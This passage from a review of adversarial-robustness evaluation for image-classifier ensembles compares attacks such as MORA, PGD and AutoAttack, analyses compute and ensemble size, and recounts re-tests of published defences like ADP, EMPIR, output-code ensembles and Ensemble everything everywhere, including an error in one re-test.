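Yu and colleagues compared MORA with PGD, the C&W attack and two forms of Auto-PGD, each of which ran for 500 iterations as five restarts of 100. In the three plots of their main text, which cover ensembles that average probabilities, MORA needed 7, 10 and 31 iterations to get below what every rival reached in 500. Their appendix shows that it sometimes needed many more:

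| Aggregation rule | DVERGE: 3, 5 and 8 members | GAL: 3, 5 and 8 members |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities | 7, 8, 10 | 213, 14, 31 |
| Majority vote | 82, 26, 50 | none marked, 28, 34 |
| Summed logits | 20, 21, 23 | 412, 22, 31 |

The slow cases are all ensembles of three GAL members, which have almost no robustness, so MORA had little left to gain. When the members voted, MORA ended at 0.87% after 500 iterations, and the full AutoAttack suite reached 0.56%.

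At iteration 7 of 100, the cosine schedule still gives a step of almost 2ε, and at iteration 31 about 1.6ε. MORA was therefore still taking steps larger than the perturbation budget ε when it overtook the other attacks. Long steps can find the easier adversarial examples quickly if the attack checks the ensemble's decision at every iteration and stops at the first success. The shorter steps later in the run are for the images on which the attack has not yet succeeded.

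In the main-text plots, a version of MORA without its changing weights was faster at first but made little progress after about ten iterations, while the full attack kept improving. A tester using only the version without changing weights would see the curve flatten and might conclude that the remaining images were safe.

Larger attack suites have the same weakness. Against three DVERGE members that average their probabilities, Adaptive Auto Attack, a suite that adapts its starting points, left 33.4% accuracy with up to 12,000 iterations. AutoAttack left 30.6% with up to 4,900, and MORA left 25.8% with 500. Similarly, Adaptive PGD did not improve between 100 and 1,000 iterations in Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' tests on randomized ensembles.

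A tester can plot the surrogate loss next to the accuracy to tell whether an attack has too few iterations or a poor objective. If the loss is still rising at the end, the attack needs more iterations. If the loss has levelled off at about the same value from every random start, the tester should change the objective, for example by restarting from the final point with a loss on only the weakest members that are still correct. If this soon fools the ensemble, the first objective was at fault.

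Curves of accuracy against iterations can also mislead because both step schedules depend on the planned length of the run. Croce and Hein found that Auto-PGD raises the loss more slowly when given more iterations, but reaches a higher loss by the end. The attack therefore looks weaker at iteration 50 of a 1,000-iteration run than at the end of a 50-iteration run.

The horizontal axis may also combine several runs. MORA's 500 iterations are five runs of 100, each with an objective that balances the weighted members and the ensemble's own output differently. A drop in accuracy after iteration 100 may therefore come from the new objective rather than the extra iterations.

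Stopping the attack at its first success also changes the curve. On an ensemble of three DVERGE members that average their probabilities, it lowered accuracy from 44.5% to 40.2%.

When the total number of iterations is fixed, more restarts mean shorter runs. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) divided 100 iterations into one, two or five runs on six single networks. Five short runs left accuracy 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than one long run. This result may not hold for ensembles, where different starts can lead the attack to different groups of members.

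### What each member adds to the cost

MORA's full version makes up to 500 untargeted iterations and 100 for each of nine target classes. With eight members, that is up to 8 × 500 = 4,000 untargeted and 8 × 100 × 9 = 7,200 targeted member passes per input, or 11,200 in total. The targeted iterations nearly tripled the maximum number of passes for a fairly small gain, lowering accuracy by between 0.03 and 2.8 points across the 36 ensembles in Yu and colleagues' main comparison.

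The attack needs less computation in practice, because it stops on each image as soon as it succeeds. For the same reason, robust ensembles take longer to test. On the CIFAR-10 test set, the full attack took 11 minutes for eight ADP members and 169 minutes for eight DVERGE members. Eight DVERGE members took more than five times as long as three, which needed 31 minutes, because each iteration was slower and the attack failed on more images.

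AutoAttack requires even more computation. An image that withstands every attack in the suite goes through 1,900 gradient iterations, which means at least 15,200 member passes with eight members. Square then adds as many as 40,000 forward computations.

Compute grows with the number of members at a rate that depends on the method. The table gives the maximum number of member passes per input for 100 steps per search.

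| Attack | 3 members | 9 members | 101 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sampled members per step | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| All members at every step | 300 | 900 | 10,100 |
| Lattice climber, one order | 600 | 4,500 | 515,100 |
| Every bare majority separately | 600 | 63,000 | about 10³³ |

The last row grows so fast because the number of bare majorities rises from 126 with nine members to about 2 × 10²⁹ with 101. Even at a billion majorities per second, trying each one once would take about six trillion years. Devvrit and colleagues' strategy of attacking the weakest correct member scales much better. Each step needs a forward computation through every member to find the weakest one, but only one backward computation.

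### Sampling the members

Sampling a few members at each step keeps the computation per gradient constant as the ensemble grows, but makes the gradient noisy. Suppose the gradients of 101 members for one pixel value average +0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the averages of random samples are roughly normally distributed, a sample of four gives the right sign about 66% of the time, and a sample of 25 about 87%. PGD takes a full step in either case, so with four members it moves this pixel value the wrong way on about one step in three. Averaging the gradients of ten such steps would give the right sign about 90% of the time, provided the gradients don't change much between steps.

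The largest test of sampling comes from transfer attacks. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked four networks at each of ten steps, drawn at random from 20 public ImageNet networks. A given network has an 11% chance of never being drawn, so the attack uses about 18 of the 20 on average. They then tested whether the altered images fooled eight other models.

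With momentum added to the attack, the sampled version fooled those models 88.4% of the time, compared with 72.6% for a fixed set of four. Using all 20 at every step reached 93.2% but took five times as much computation. The sampled version's advantage over the fixed four ranged from 3 to 15.8 points across eight variants of the attack, and was smallest where the fixed four already did well.

The attacker used these networks to craft the attack, and nobody was using them together as a defense. A change that fools many unknown models may not be the best way to fool a majority of 20 known ones. There is little evidence on defended ensembles beyond Grefenstette and colleagues' finding that attacking one random member at each step was slightly weaker than attacking all four.

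Sampling also saves less computation on a vote than the table suggests, because the attacker has to check the altered image against the real vote, which takes a forward pass through every member. With 101 members, checking at each of 100 steps takes 10,100 forward passes, while checking every tenth step takes 1,010. The attacker can also use the outputs from each check to sample only from the members that still classify the image correctly.

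### Robustness and ensemble size

Ensembles trained for diversity mostly become more robust as members are added, at least up to eight. The table shows the accuracy of majority votes under the full version of MORA.

| Training method | Budget | 3 members | 5 members | 8 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 0.01 | 0.29% | 0.62% | 1.65% |
| GAL | 0.01 | 0.35% | 12.25% | 20.16% |
| DVERGE | 0.01 | 22.91% | 34.46% | 46.10% |
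| TRS | 0.01 | 5.44% | 8.38% | 10.69% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 0.03 | 38.24% | 36.01% | 34.03% |

Accuracy also rises with size for the first four methods under the other two aggregation rules, but the gain nearly disappears at a budget of 0.03.

A weak attack can make a larger ensemble look less robust than a smaller one when it is actually more robust. Yu and colleagues evaluated ADP ensembles that average their members' probabilities. The accuracy originally reported for the defence fell from 29.1% with three members to 20.2% with eight, but under MORA, a stronger attack, it rose from 0.3% to 1.3%. The original attack had overestimated the robustness of the smaller ensemble by more.

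The last row of the table shows the opposite effect, and a weak attack distorts this one too. Under PGD, the accuracy of the vote of adversarially trained DVERGE members seems to fall 18 points, from 55.4% to 37.2%, as the ensemble grows from three to eight members. Under MORA, it falls 4.2 points.

Accuracy also drops by more than three points under the other two rules, so voting is not the main cause of this fall. The members themselves probably differ between ensemble sizes. Yu and colleagues compared separate ensembles of each size, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 83.7% to 86.5% as robust accuracy fell. Adversarial training often involves this trade-off. With more members, DVERGE training may put more weight on diversity and less on each member's own robustness. Random draws from ordinary adversarially trained members did not show this decline under the lattice climber attack,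 where eight members were slightly more accurate than three.

In theory, larger votes can look much safer than this. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) considers votes of models that perform almost equally well on a task. It proves that if an attack fools each member independently, the probability that the vote fails decreases exponentially with the number of members. For example, if the attack fools each member with a probability of 40%, a vote of three fails 35% of the time and a vote of nine fails 27% of the time.

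Adding members to a majority vote helps only if each member is right more often than not. If an attack fools each member with a probability of 60%, growing from three members to nine raises the vote's failure rate from 65% to 73%. These figures assume that members fail independently, which is a poor assumption for a white-box attack because it looks for a change that fools many members at once.

A larger ensemble may also include weaker members. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested combinations of the best three, five and seven spam detectors against text messages altered without using gradients. Majority voting did worse as the group grew, and a rule that needs only a minority of the votes did best. Since the larger groups included lower-ranked detectors, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of quality.

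Little is known about ensembles of more than about ten networks. Researchers have mostly tested the attacks designed for votes and random draws on ensembles of three to eight. Xue and Roshan's group ran HopSkipJump on votes of 100 small networks, but with only a few images, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a pool of 20 classifiers without voting. Results for three ensemble sizes from one training method can't show whether robustness keeps rising, levels off or falls at 20 or 100 members, particularly when the best attack on such an ensemble may need too much computation to run.

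### Attack suites with a fixed budget

Recent work on attack suites tries to make attacks more effective with the same computation, but has mostly tested single networks. Xie and colleagues' probability margin attack (PMA) raises the difference between the highest wrong-class probability and the true class's probability. It uses only one of these probabilities for the first 25 of its 100 steps, then switches to the difference. PMA took about 3% of AutoAttack's running time, and the model accuracy it measured was usually within 0.3 points of AutoAttack's. A suite of PMA and targeted Auto-PGD took 25% of AutoAttack's time and reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did on all 29 models.

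Two of those 29 models were ensembles of a kind, which mix the outputs of an accurate classifier and a robust one. They were also the models on which the choice of attack mattered most:

| Model | PGD on cross-entropy | AutoAttack | PMA with targeted Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed classifier, CIFAR-10 | 74.96% | 68.06% | 67.91% |
| Mixed classifier, ImageNet | 67.55% | 58.31% | 58.22% |

PGD overestimated the mixed classifiers' accuracy on two datasets by 6.9 and 9.2 points relative to AutoAttack. It overestimated the accuracy of single networks on the same datasets by 2.0 to 3.6 points. Xie and colleagues also combined 17 attacks on the CIFAR-10 models. This lowered the mixed classifier's accuracy to 67.07%, a point below its accuracy under AutoAttack, but lowered the accuracy of the nine single networks by less than 0.2 points. The later attacks in the list still made the mixed classifier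 misclassify a few more images, but had almost no further effect on the single networks.

A weak attack could have made the ensemble look like the best defence. Xie and colleagues tested five ImageNet models on a new collection of images and measured how often the predicted label stayed the same under attack. Under PGD on cross-entropy, the ensemble (a mixed classifier) kept its label on 29.5% of images, compared with 20.3% to 22.8% for the four single networks. Under AutoAttack, which they ran on 10,000 of the images, the figures were 16.6% for the ensemble and 16.3% to 17.6% for the single networks.

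PMA's loss may work less well on other ensembles. The gradient of a member's probability is close to zero when that member is very confident, so the loss could give too little weight to confident members that an attacker still needs to fool. The results on mixed classifiers don't show whether this happens in votes of five or more networks.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lets the tester choose between attack suites of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, where each forward or backward pass through a model counts as one query. A greedy procedure builds the suites on 17 models by repeatedly giving more queries to the attack that improves the result most per query. The attacks search for the smallest change that fools a model, so a single run gives the accuracy at every perturbation budget.

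In the ℓ∞ norm, 8,700 of the 12,000 queries go to random restarts and only 100 to targeted attacks. Xie and colleagues preferred one long run, but they had only 100 iterations in total to divide, so the two results don't conflict. The largest suite was tested on 13 models not used to build the suites. At the usual ℓ∞ budget, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of them. In the ℓ2 norm, it matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points.

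None of the 30 models in the study appears to be an ensemble classifier. All the attacks in the suites use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that they don't faithfully test defences that mask gradients or have non-differentiable parts. That would include a hard majority vote. For an eight-member ensemble with a usable gradient, 12,000 queries would mean 48,000 member passes per image, more than four times the maximum for MORA's full version.

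Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save queries when comparing a new defence with an established one. If the new model's accuracy after 4,000 queries is already below the established model's after 12,000 at every perturbation budget, the tester can reject it, because more queries can only lower its accuracy. This works only if the suite is about equally good at attacking both models. If the established model is an ensemble with masked gradients, its measured accuracy after 12,000 queries may still be far above its true robust accuracy, and the tester could reject a new single network that is more robust.

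## Re-tests of published ensemble defences

Designers usually test a new defence with existing attacks. Other researchers may later attack it with a method built for that defence, called an adaptive attack. The best-documented re-tests of ensembles cover defences from 2017 to 2024. All of these defences were weaker than their designers had hoped, but for different reasons, and one re-test contained a serious error.

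### Combinations of weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They attacked three combinations designed to detect altered images, so the attacker had to fool the classifier and evade detection.

Feature squeezing runs one classifier on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer colour levels, and a copy smoothed with a median filter. If the class probabilities for any two versions differ too much, the system rejects the image. Its designers reported that it distinguished altered images from unaltered ones 99.74% of the time, but they used attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

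Warren He and colleagues searched for the smallest change, measured by the ℓ2 norm, that caused a wrong answer. They followed gradients through the original and smoothed versions of the image together. Reducing the colour levels rounds the pixel values, which removes the gradient, so they used the colour-reduced version only to check whether a candidate image would pass the detector. The attack succeeded on every image they tried. On handwritten digits the average change was 4.76, compared with 3.86 against colour reduction alone and 1.38 with no defence.

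On CIFAR-10, the attack on colour reduction alone was probably poor. Its average change was 0.945, compared with 0.601 for the attack on the combination. An image passes the combined test only if all three versions get similar probabilities, so a change that beats the combination will usually beat colour reduction as well.

The next combination had 21 members for classifying handwritten digits: a generalist that covered all ten classes and 20 specialists that each covered a subset. If the generalist and every specialist that covered a class predicted it, the system averaged their outputs. Otherwise it averaged the outputs of all 21, which tended to give low confidence, and its designers proposed treating low confidence as a sign of attack. He and colleagues chose a target class and added up the losses of all the members that covered it. They obtained confident, unanimous wrong answers on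 every image. The changes to the images were only 6% larger than those needed to fool a single network with similar confidence.

The last combination joined three unrelated detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. This increased the average change the attack needed on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to 0.18. A change that fooled one of the two stronger detectors also fooled the other about half the time, and the weakest more than 90% of the time. But the attack didn't need this transfer, because it optimised against all three detectors at once.

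### ADP, EMPIR and output codes

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences, including three ensembles, from three leading machine-learning conferences. They substantially lowered the measured robustness of all thirteen. They had contacted all the designers beforehand, and the designers of twelve defences confirmed the results.

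The designers of ADP had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. They had used PGD and two close relatives of it, each with ten steps of a tenth of the budget, which is too few to cross from one edge of the budget to the other. Tramèr and colleagues started from the designers' own code and trained networks, and improved the attack one change at a time:

| Attack, with each row adding to the one above | Accuracy |
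|---|---|
| PGD with ten steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| B&B on the remaining images | 5% |
| B&B repeated several times | 0% |

The step size and the number of steps account for 38 of the 48 points, so bad tuning of the attack explains most of the result but not all of it. Steps beyond 250 made no difference, so a tester who checked only for convergence would have stopped at 10%. B&B found the remaining adversarial examples because it starts from a heavily altered image that is already misclassified and works back towards the original. Yu and colleagues later found that even the best standard attacks considerably overestimate the robustness of ensemble defences.

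Two of the original results suggested that the attack was too weak. At a budget of 0.02, ADP appeared more robust than an adversarially trained network, by 30.4% to 27.8%. PGD also did worse from random starts than from the unaltered image, as one would expect if its steps were too few and too short.

EMPIR combines three networks by majority vote. One uses ordinary numerical precision, and the other two store their weights and intermediate values in two to four bits. Its designers reported 13.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.1 after 40 steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities, ran PGD for 100 steps on the cross-entropy of the average, and measured 1.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. Every change allowed at 0.031 is also allowed at 0.1, so the true accuracy at 0.1 can't exceed 1.5%.

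The flaw in the original test of EMPIR is less clear. The low-precision layers have no useful gradient, but the designers had already used a substitute gradient similar to BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues note that a majority vote can be numerically unstable, but they replaced the vote with averaged probabilities and more than doubled the number of steps at the same time, so their test doesn't separate the two effects. They knew that averaged probabilities don't match a vote and kept them only because the attack worked. All three members were probably so weak that the mismatch hardly mattered.

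*Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (Verma and Swami, 2019) proposed the output-code defence, which gives each class its own string of bits and trains each member to predict one bit. The ensemble predicts the class whose string is closest to the members' outputs. If the strings for "cat" and "dog" differ in six places, an attacker has to flip about three members' bits before "dog" is as close as "cat".

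The designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure must be wrong, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn every image the same grey. The designers nevertheless treated the drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues found the probable cause in the code. It passed each member's output through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, then took a logarithm, applied a softmax, and took another logarithm for the cross-entropy. At an output of 20, for example, single-precision arithmetic rounds the sigmoid to exactly 1 and its gradient to 0. Accuracy fell below 20% when they removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and switched to a margin loss. They brought it below 5% by targeting each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts each, and accepting any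 success along the way. Because they made the repair and changed the loss at the same time, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

The re-test refuted the reported figures but not the idea behind them. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks* (2023) tested output-code ensembles again, this time with adaptive attacks, and found them more robust than ordinary ensembles of convolutional networks. Adversarial training designed for such ensembles made them even more robust.

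### How Ensemble everything everywhere works

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) presented a defence that appeared to match or beat the best adversarially trained networks without adversarial training. The paper reported 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. The leading entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had 73.7% and 42.7%. Light adversarial training raised the defence's figures to 78% and 51%.

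The defence first makes four copies of the image at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarges them all to the original size, and feeds them together to one network. It adds noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. These changes are random, so the same image gives a different gradient at each query.

The members of the ensemble are small linear classifiers attached to the network's layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an image is altered to fool the last layer, the classifiers on most earlier layers still assign it to its original class. Attacks on one group of layers (early, middle or late) rarely fooled the other groups. An attacker therefore has to fool many layers at once.

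A rule called CrossMax combines the layers. It subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, so that the layer's top class scores 0. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest score across the layers from every layer's score. In the published code, the class's final score is the third-highest of the resulting scores. When the members are separate networks of similar quality, the final score is the median instead.

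An invented example with three layers and two classes shows the effect. The attacker has fooled only layer 3, but very strongly.

| Layer | Dog logit | Car logit | Dog after the first subtraction | Car after the first subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |

Summing the logits gives "car", by 23 to 7. In CrossMax, the second subtraction changes nothing here because each class's highest score is already 0. The medians are 0 for "dog" and −1 for "car", so the ensemble predicts "dog", and layer 3 can't outweigh the other two.

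The example also shows how CrossMax can hide gradients. The score of −1 is layer 2's car logit minus its dog logit. The score of 0 for "dog" is a logit minus itself, so small changes to the image don't affect it. The whole gradient therefore comes from layer 2. As the attack changes the image, another layer may take the middle position, which would suddenly change the gradient's direction. This switching, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended to frustrate attackers, hinders testers in the same way.

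They tested the defence with the version of AutoAttack made for randomized classifiers. The 72% came from 128 images, which gives a sampling error of about four points. For the CIFAR-100 result, their table also lists a lower figure, 37.3%, after the last attack. The difference probably comes from the classifier's randomness, since an altered image that fools it once may not fool it again.

Their main evidence against gradient masking was that recognisable features of a class appeared when they altered images, without a tight budget, to raise that class's score. Adversarially trained networks often behave this way. They also tried leaving out or reordering the two subtractions in CrossMax. With ten separate networks and a budget of 4/255, the published order kept 22% accuracy and every alternative kept 4% or less. But each alternative is a different classifier that may also be easier to attack,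 so this comparison can't distinguish robustness from gradient masking.

### The re-test and its error

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code. The larger CIFAR-10 model that had scored 72% was not public. Their version kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under the original attack. They plotted the loss around an image and found sharp spikes everywhere. Switching off the randomness removed most of the spikes but left a dip where a gradient search could get stuck.

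To get around CrossMax, they attacked a copy of the model that averaged the layers' logits instead. In that copy, every layer contributes to the gradient at every step, so the attack works on all of them together. They then tested the altered images on the real defence. To deal with the randomness, they averaged each gradient over many random draws. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.

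| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the averaged copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more draws and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a version of Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Bypassing CrossMax made the largest single difference on CIFAR-10, at 21 points. Changes made to the images without CrossMax still worked well against it, which indicates that it was hiding weaknesses rather than protecting the images. Averaging 100 draws at each of 400 steps takes 40,000 forward and backward passes per image. In a separate test on 32 images, using more than 100 draws gave no consistent improvement.

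The Auto-PGD version, from an independent re-test by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, allowed changes of three times the budget for the first 30% of the steps and twice the budget for the next 30%, then finished within the real budget. The larger early budgets help the search get past obstacles close to the original image. This version reached 13.8% and 15.9%, so two groups using different attacks got similar results.

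An earlier version of the re-test, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, 2024), reported much lower figures of 4% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100. These figures were wrong because the attack exceeded its own limit on changes to the image. It ran in up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round to 8/255, but measured that change from the previous round's output instead of the original image.

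Fort found the error when he tried to reproduce the attack and tracked the size of the change. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports that the change reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. It could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds, which is more than enough to turn any image grey. The re-test's first author confirmed the error in December 2024, and Tramèr apologised for it publicly two days later.

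For the corrected version, which appeared in February 2025, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images to disk and checked them with a separate script that used no information about the attack. This check would have caught the original mistake at once.

Fort published his note two weeks before the correction, so he was responding to the 1% and 4% figures, not the later ones. He reported that a stronger model, with classifiers on all 54 layers, had a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under attacks that stayed within the budget. This figure is an upper bound from an attack he describes only briefly, and it is compatible with the corrected 13.6%, which came from a smaller model and a documented attack.

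He also argued that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures. At a lecture he showed the audience two altered images, a house that the model now classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. Most people, choosing from a short list of classes, agreed with the model. If an attack changes what a picture shows, the original label is no longer right. But two chosen images and a short list of answers can't establish how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of the changes in their own altered images resembled the new class.

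The defence still has some robustness, since an ordinary network's accuracy falls to about zero at this budget. But the defence's 14% accuracy on CIFAR-100 is about a third of what the best adversarially trained network had on the leaderboard.

### What the warning signs would have caught

Athalye and colleagues' signs of gradient masking, such as a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, work better on some of these defences than on others. The output-code ensemble clearly failed the test with a very large budget. ADP's published results showed none of the usual signs, because the main problem with its evaluation was a badly tuned attack rather than masking. Ensemble everything everywhere showed no obvious problem under large changes, where attacks produced convincing pictures of the target class, but it still masked its gradients within the smaller budget used to judge its robustness.

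*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that used the absence of five signs of gradient obfuscation to argue that a defence was sound. Its counterexample is parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or intermediate values at every query. Each query goes to a slightly different network, much as in a randomized ensemble. The defence's designers report that it passes all five checks.

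Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise, both times with adversarial training at 4/255. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the noise seemed to raise accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below the 50.9% without the noise. The checks probably missed the problem because the noise only blurs the gradients, so an iterative attack still beats a one-step attack and a larger budget still helps.

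Random draws can hide another sign. On Boytsov and colleagues' randomized ensemble with denoising front ends, black-box attacks barely outperformed white-box attacks. For ensembles with few members, an attack that accounts for each member reveals more than any item on the list. Dbouk and Shanbhag show ImageNet photographs on which adaptive PGD fooled neither member of a randomized ensemble while ARC fooled both.

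A more direct check, proposed by Zimmermann and colleagues in 2022, is to plant adversarial examples and see whether the attack finds them. The tester replaces the classifier's last layer with a new one, trained so that every input has a nearby input with a different label. A sound attack should find nearly all of these. When Zhang and colleagues applied the test to Ensemble everything everywhere, the original attack found only 60%. The test shows that an attack is too weak without anyone building a better one. But passing it doesn't prove that an attack is good, since the planted examples may be easier to find than the real ones.

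### Attacks in papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent ensemble papers have mostly adopted AutoAttack but seldom use attacks made for ensembles. *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT). When CEAT trains one of three members, it gives more weight to images on which the other two disagree, because the one being trained may decide the answer. The ensemble averages its members' probabilities. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results, including those for FASTEN, an earlier ensemble method.

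| Training method | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 45.98% | 36.05% |
| DVERGE | 48.72% | 44.27% |
| FASTEN | 51.44% | 47.71% |
| CEAT, favouring ordinary accuracy | 52.07% | 46.74% |
| CEAT, favouring robustness | 59.25% | 51.75% |

The choice of attack changes the ranking. The version of CEAT that favours ordinary accuracy beats FASTEN under PGD but loses to it under AutoAttack. The more robust version leads FASTEN by 7.8 points under PGD but by only 4.0 under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues also ran PGD with momentum, which was weaker than plain PGD against every method, and a 20-step attack on the C&W loss. They list no attack that reweights the members as MORA does. CEAT adds a term to the training loss that keeps a member's output similar on altered and unaltered images. Tramèr and colleagues advise testers to reconsider the attack's loss whenever a defence changes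 the training loss, so CEAT's four-point lead under AutoAttack needs a test that does this.

In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (June 2026) split the input features into subsets, train a small classifier on each, and send each query to a random selection of these classifiers. They also use a different measure of success. To choose the subsets, they score each feature by how much the original model's accuracy drops when they shuffle the feature and how little accuracy changes when they add small random noise to it. Robustness to random noise is weak evidence of robustness to worst-case changes, so an attacker may still be able to exploit a high-scoring feature.

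Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues measure robustness by the number of queries an attacker needs. Their attacker sees only labels and uses multi-line search, which runs binary searches along chosen feature directions to find the decision boundary. Multi-line search was designed for convex classifiers, but an ensemble of this kind generally isn't convex, and its answers change between queries. A higher query count may therefore only mean that the attack works poorly against randomness. A method such as PopSkipJump, which is designed for noisy answers, would be a better test. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues say that their framework allows tests with other query-based attacks.

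Some designers do attack the whole system. *Blending Adversarial Training and Representation-Conditional Purification via Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Ballarin and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that cleans up an input in a randomized way and combines the resulting predictions. The paper reports better results than earlier defences on three image datasets, using white-box attacks that run through the complete randomized process. This is the right kind of test, but it is hard to do correctly. Other researchers showed in 2025 that the reported robustness of a related family of defences, which clean images with diffusion models, had depended on tests with incorrect gradients and too few random draws. These defences remained vulnerable even when they took a majority vote over several cleaned copies.

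### Automated re-tests and selection bias

Re-tests take skilled work, and several groups have tried to automate them. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a tool with more than 50 attacks that screens a model for gradient masking before running the slower attacks. The tool was right about masking in 92% of the cases it flagged. That figure doesn't measure how many masked defences it missed, which matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a robust accuracy figure. The tool also has a faster screening score, which puts about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order as AutoAttack does. But this agreement doesn't help with a defence whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates, such as Ensemble everything everywhere.

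Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because for any attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. They studied thirteen defences, four of which AutoAttack's designers had also tested. On two of those four, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while the hand-made attacks by Tramèr and colleagues succeeded completely. Their argument applies to a fixed suite of attacks such as AutoAttack, but it has less force against an AI agent that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it.

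Carlini and others tested such agents in 2025. Talluri reports that the best agent broke 75% of defences written as simplified exercises but only 13% of defences in their original research code. A stronger language model reached 54% and 21% respectively. These figures probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026. An automated attacker can also repeat the mistake in the first re-test of Ensemble everything everywhere, so its attacks need a separate budget check, as people's do.

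Ensemble defences fail less often than the record of broken ones suggests, because researchers mostly re-test a defence when something about it looks suspicious or its claims are unusually strong. Researchers who fail to break a defence also have less reason to publish. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this bias by choosing their thirteen defences before attacking them and reporting every result. But they chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, and picked the output-code ensemble partly because another ensemble had already failed.

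Even if the three ensembles had been sampled at random, three failures out of three would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as low as 37% among all published ensembles. For thirteen failures among thirteen defences of all kinds, the corresponding rate is 79%. An ensemble that nobody has re-tested might or might not fail, and the robust accuracy reported in its paper is only an upper bound.
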